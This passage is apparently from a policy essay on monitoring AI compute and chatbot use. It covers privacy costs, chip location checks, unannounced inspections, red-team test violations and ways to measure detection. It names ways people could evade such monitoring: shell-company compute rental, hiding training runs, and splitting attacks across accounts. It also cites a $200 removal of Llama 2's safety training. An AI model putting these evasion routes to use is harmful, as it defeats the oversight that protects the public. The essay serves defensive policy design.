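Identity checks cost more in staff time. The American rule proposed in 2024 would have given cloud companies and their foreign resellers a year to build a customer identification programme, according to Mondaq (2024), a legal news site. Such costs are hardest on small companies. If a programme cost $2 million a year, it would take 10% of revenue at a provider earning $20 million and 0.01% at one earning $20 billion.

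A fixed threshold will also cover more companies over time. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting enough computing power for 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million. If prices fell by 30% a year, the same computation would cost about $3 million after ten years, and many start-ups could afford it.

### Secrets, conversations and false accusations

Leaks from the regulator could be among the largest harms of monitoring. Sastry and colleagues note that AI companies keep the details of their training secret, sometimes even from most of their own employees. A regulator that collected those details would become another target for spies. If poor security led to a leak, rivals could learn how much they would need to spend to build a similar model, which could speed up the race the regulator was trying to slow.

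Usage monitoring affects far more people, because the provider's software reads their conversations. Some users will stop asking about an illness or a legal problem if they think a stranger might read the question. Others will come under suspicion. In the earlier example of a million accounts, the detector flagged about 111 innocent accounts for each malicious one, so a provider that banned every flagged account would mostly harm innocent people.

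Officials could also use the data for other purposes. A list of who rents large amounts of compute could help a government favour friendly companies or pressure critics, and Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance could help entrench authoritarian regimes. Washington's council addressed a similar danger in its camera rules, which barred operators from reading flyers that people were handing out or choosing whom to watch because of their race.

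A less obvious drawback of monitoring is overconfidence. Gaffney and colleagues note that cameras may make people feel safer and take fewer precautions. Prosecutors in Baltimore found that some juries expected to see footage and gave too much weight to its absence. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it treated a clean log as proof that nothing had happened.

### Can a scheme protect privacy and still work?

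Advocates reply that a well-designed scheme needs very little private information. Sastry and colleagues would exclude consumer hardware. They estimate that only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was an AI chip for data centres. They also suggest technology that would show a regulator only whether a computation followed the rules, perhaps as a single yes or no. Nuclear inspectors have developed similar "information barriers", which confirm facts about a warhead without revealing its design.

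This is a good solution for routine checks on compute, if engineers can make the technology secure. It is less complete when a check returns "no", because an investigator then has to know what happened. The law therefore needs to set out who can see more and what evidence they must have first. Requiring a court order would be sensible, provided a judge can issue one before the training run ends.

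It's a much weaker answer for chatbots, because even though a provider can let its staff see only flagged conversations, the software that flags them still has to read everything. Storing conversations for less time would help privacy but make investigations harder.

Another reply is to leave the data with companies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, says that under the bill companies would receive the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The group rightly rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that let the US government read people's messages. A location check doesn't require access to anything a chip is computing.

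But a company that sells chips has little reason to look hard for evidence that its customers are smugglers. CSET recommends that a trusted third party run the servers to avoid this conflict of interest. That seems the better design, since it keeps the raw data away from the government without relying on the seller to investigate its own sales.

Privacy rules that limit what staff may look at probably reduce *d* less than rules that prevent them from looking in time. In the camera research, Washington restricted live monitoring and saw no effect on crime, and the Urban Institute suggests that the limits may have been partly responsible. Washington also had the fewest cameras of the three cities, so the comparison can't establish whether they were. Baltimore limited where each camera could point and gave operators a manual of what they could and could not watch, but still monitored the screens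 around the clock.

### Pay for the response first

The response is usually the best part of a scheme to improve first, because improving it raises *d*. In the low case, the provider's staff reviewed only half of the flags. Reviewing all of them would double *d* from 0.15 to 0.30 and double the net reduction to 2.5%.

Staff also need the authority to intervene. A regulator could have the power to order a cloud company to pause a training run for a week, but then have to justify the order to a court. That could stop a run that would otherwise finish before an ordinary hearing. Officials should settle in advance who can give the order at the weekend and what happens if the company refuses.

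*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether controls built into chips can replace enforcement by institutions. The evidence from cameras suggests that they mostly can't. If a chip reports that it is in the wrong country, someone still has to go there, just as when a camera operator reports a robbery. CSET similarly expects location checks to produce leads for physical inspections.

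Automatic consequences reduce this dependence on staff. New York's speed cameras changed drivers' behaviour with a small but nearly certain fine. A chip supplier could similarly stop shipments to any customer whose chips had not responded to a location check for two weeks, and resume them once an inspector had found the chips. Since some alarms will be false, the automatic step should be mild and easy to reverse. A person should examine the case before any permanent ban or prosecution.

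### Cover the closest substitutes together

The next priority is to watch the places people would go instead, which lowers *m* and may raise *s*. Suppose three cloud companies offer the same chips at the same price. If only one checks its customers, nearly everyone it turns away can use the other two. Checks at a second company help little, because the third can still take them all. Most of the benefit comes when the last close substitute starts checking too, so a regulator does better to inspect all three lightly than one thoroughly.

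If wider coverage cut *m* from 0.8 to 0.4 in the improved low case, the net reduction would rise from 2.5% to 5.8%.

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019), which reports the Indian drunk-driving experiment mentioned earlier, supports this approach. Some police stations in Rajasthan kept their checkpoint at the best location, and others rotated it among three. Rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect, because drivers learned to avoid them.

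*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* used these results to estimate the best policy. According to its trial registry entry, half of the checks should take place on roads that had less drunk driving to begin with. If police checked only the roads with the most drunk driving, drunk drivers could still use the others.

### Make checks hard to predict

The Rajasthan trial is also evidence for unpredictable checks, which raise *d*. Polluters in American cities took advantage of a published monitoring schedule, and an AI company could do the same.

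The Chip Security Act lists "periodic" inspections as one of several methods the Commerce Department could accept. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this wording does not require random or short-notice visits, so a company could remove evidence before the inspectors arrived. Rehman is a blogger who claims no legal experience, but the objection is sound. The department could fix this in its regulations without a change to the bill.

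The bill would also give the department up to a year after enactment to require these mechanisms. Congress may include the bill in the annual defence bill this month. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip restrictions that committee members want in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

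Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order also lacked robust random spot checks.

### Protect the models and build defences

Cameras worked best when combined with several other measures, and AI monitoring probably needs other measures too. The most important is protecting a model's parameters, often called its weights, from theft. Someone with a stolen copy doesn't need a large training run, and no provider monitors their requests. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who used one chip and $200 to remove most of the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. A thief could probably do the same to a stolen model, so good security raises *s* by keeping the risk on monitored routes.

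Other measures reduce *h*, the harm people do after they move. If software makers fix serious flaws before comparable open-weight models appear, an attacker who switches to one will find fewer targets. Sastry and colleagues recommend using the most powerful models to build such defences while regulators can still govern the compute behind those models.

The effects of these measures multiply. Better staffing and wider coverage raised the net reduction in the low case to 5.8%. If secure weights and similar measures then doubled *s* to 0.6, the reduction would be 11.5%. If defences also lowered *h* from 0.9 to 0.5, it would be 14.4%, more than ten times its starting value. These improvements are hypothetical, and several would be hard to achieve, but none requires a better detector.

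### Publicise real enforcement

A regulator can raise *d* cheaply by publishing what happens to people it catches. The residents of West Garfield Park thought nobody was watching their cameras, and offenders may have thought so too. If a regulator announced that its inspectors had visited 40 data centres without notice, found violations at two and stopped chip deliveries to both, other companies could better judge their own risk.

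The regulator should keep some details private, such as the exact pattern that triggers an alarm. It also needs real cases to publicise, since a bluff is unlikely to work on large companies.

### How to find out whether a regime works

Since disasters are too rare to count, evaluators should try to measure the inputs to the formula. Sastry and colleagues suggest starting with pilot studies, and cite the Joint Verification Experiment of the 1980s, which showed that seismic instruments could detect nuclear tests.

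A regulator could then introduce the rules at different times in different places, choosing the order at random. Suppose it picks 200 of 400 data centres at random and tells their owners that unannounced chip counts will begin this year. Counts at the other 200 will begin next year. At the end of the first year, inspectors count the chips at all 400. They have to check both groups in the same way. Otherwise, the sites already being inspected would seem to have more violations simply because someone had looked.

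If a fifth of the uninspected sites had missing chips and inspections halved that share, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the shares were 10% and 5%, the chance would be slightly below 50%. The method would not work for the handful of companies that train the most capable models, because comparing three companies with three others could detect only a very large effect. It would also miss any deterrence that began early, when owners in the second group heard that inspections were coming.

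For those companies, test violations are more informative. An authorised team could try to rent compute through a shell company, hide a small training run among ordinary work, or spread a harmless imitation of an attack across many accounts. The regulator would know exactly how many test violations took place, which it never knows about real ones. The team should include people who are good at evasion, and the staff who respond should not know about the tests in advance.

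A scheme that caught all 30 test violations could still miss nearly one real violation in ten. If it caught 16 out of 20, its true detection rate could be from about 56% to 94%.

Providers and regulators should publish how much activity their logs cover, what share of test violations their software flags, what share of flags someone reviews, how often a review leads to action, and how long it takes. They should also publish how many innocent people they banned or reported, as far as appeals reveal it. These figures would show whether a scheme needed better software or more reviewers, without exposing anyone's conversations.

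Displacement is the hardest input to measure, and evaluators need to prepare before the rules begin by listing the most likely substitutes and recording how much activity each one has. For a rule on cloud compute, evaluators could track rental prices and new data centres in countries the rule doesn't cover. For a ban on malicious accounts, providers could share signs that banned users have returned, as suggested earlier. Both methods would miss some displacement, so evaluators should treat their estimate of *m* as a minimum.
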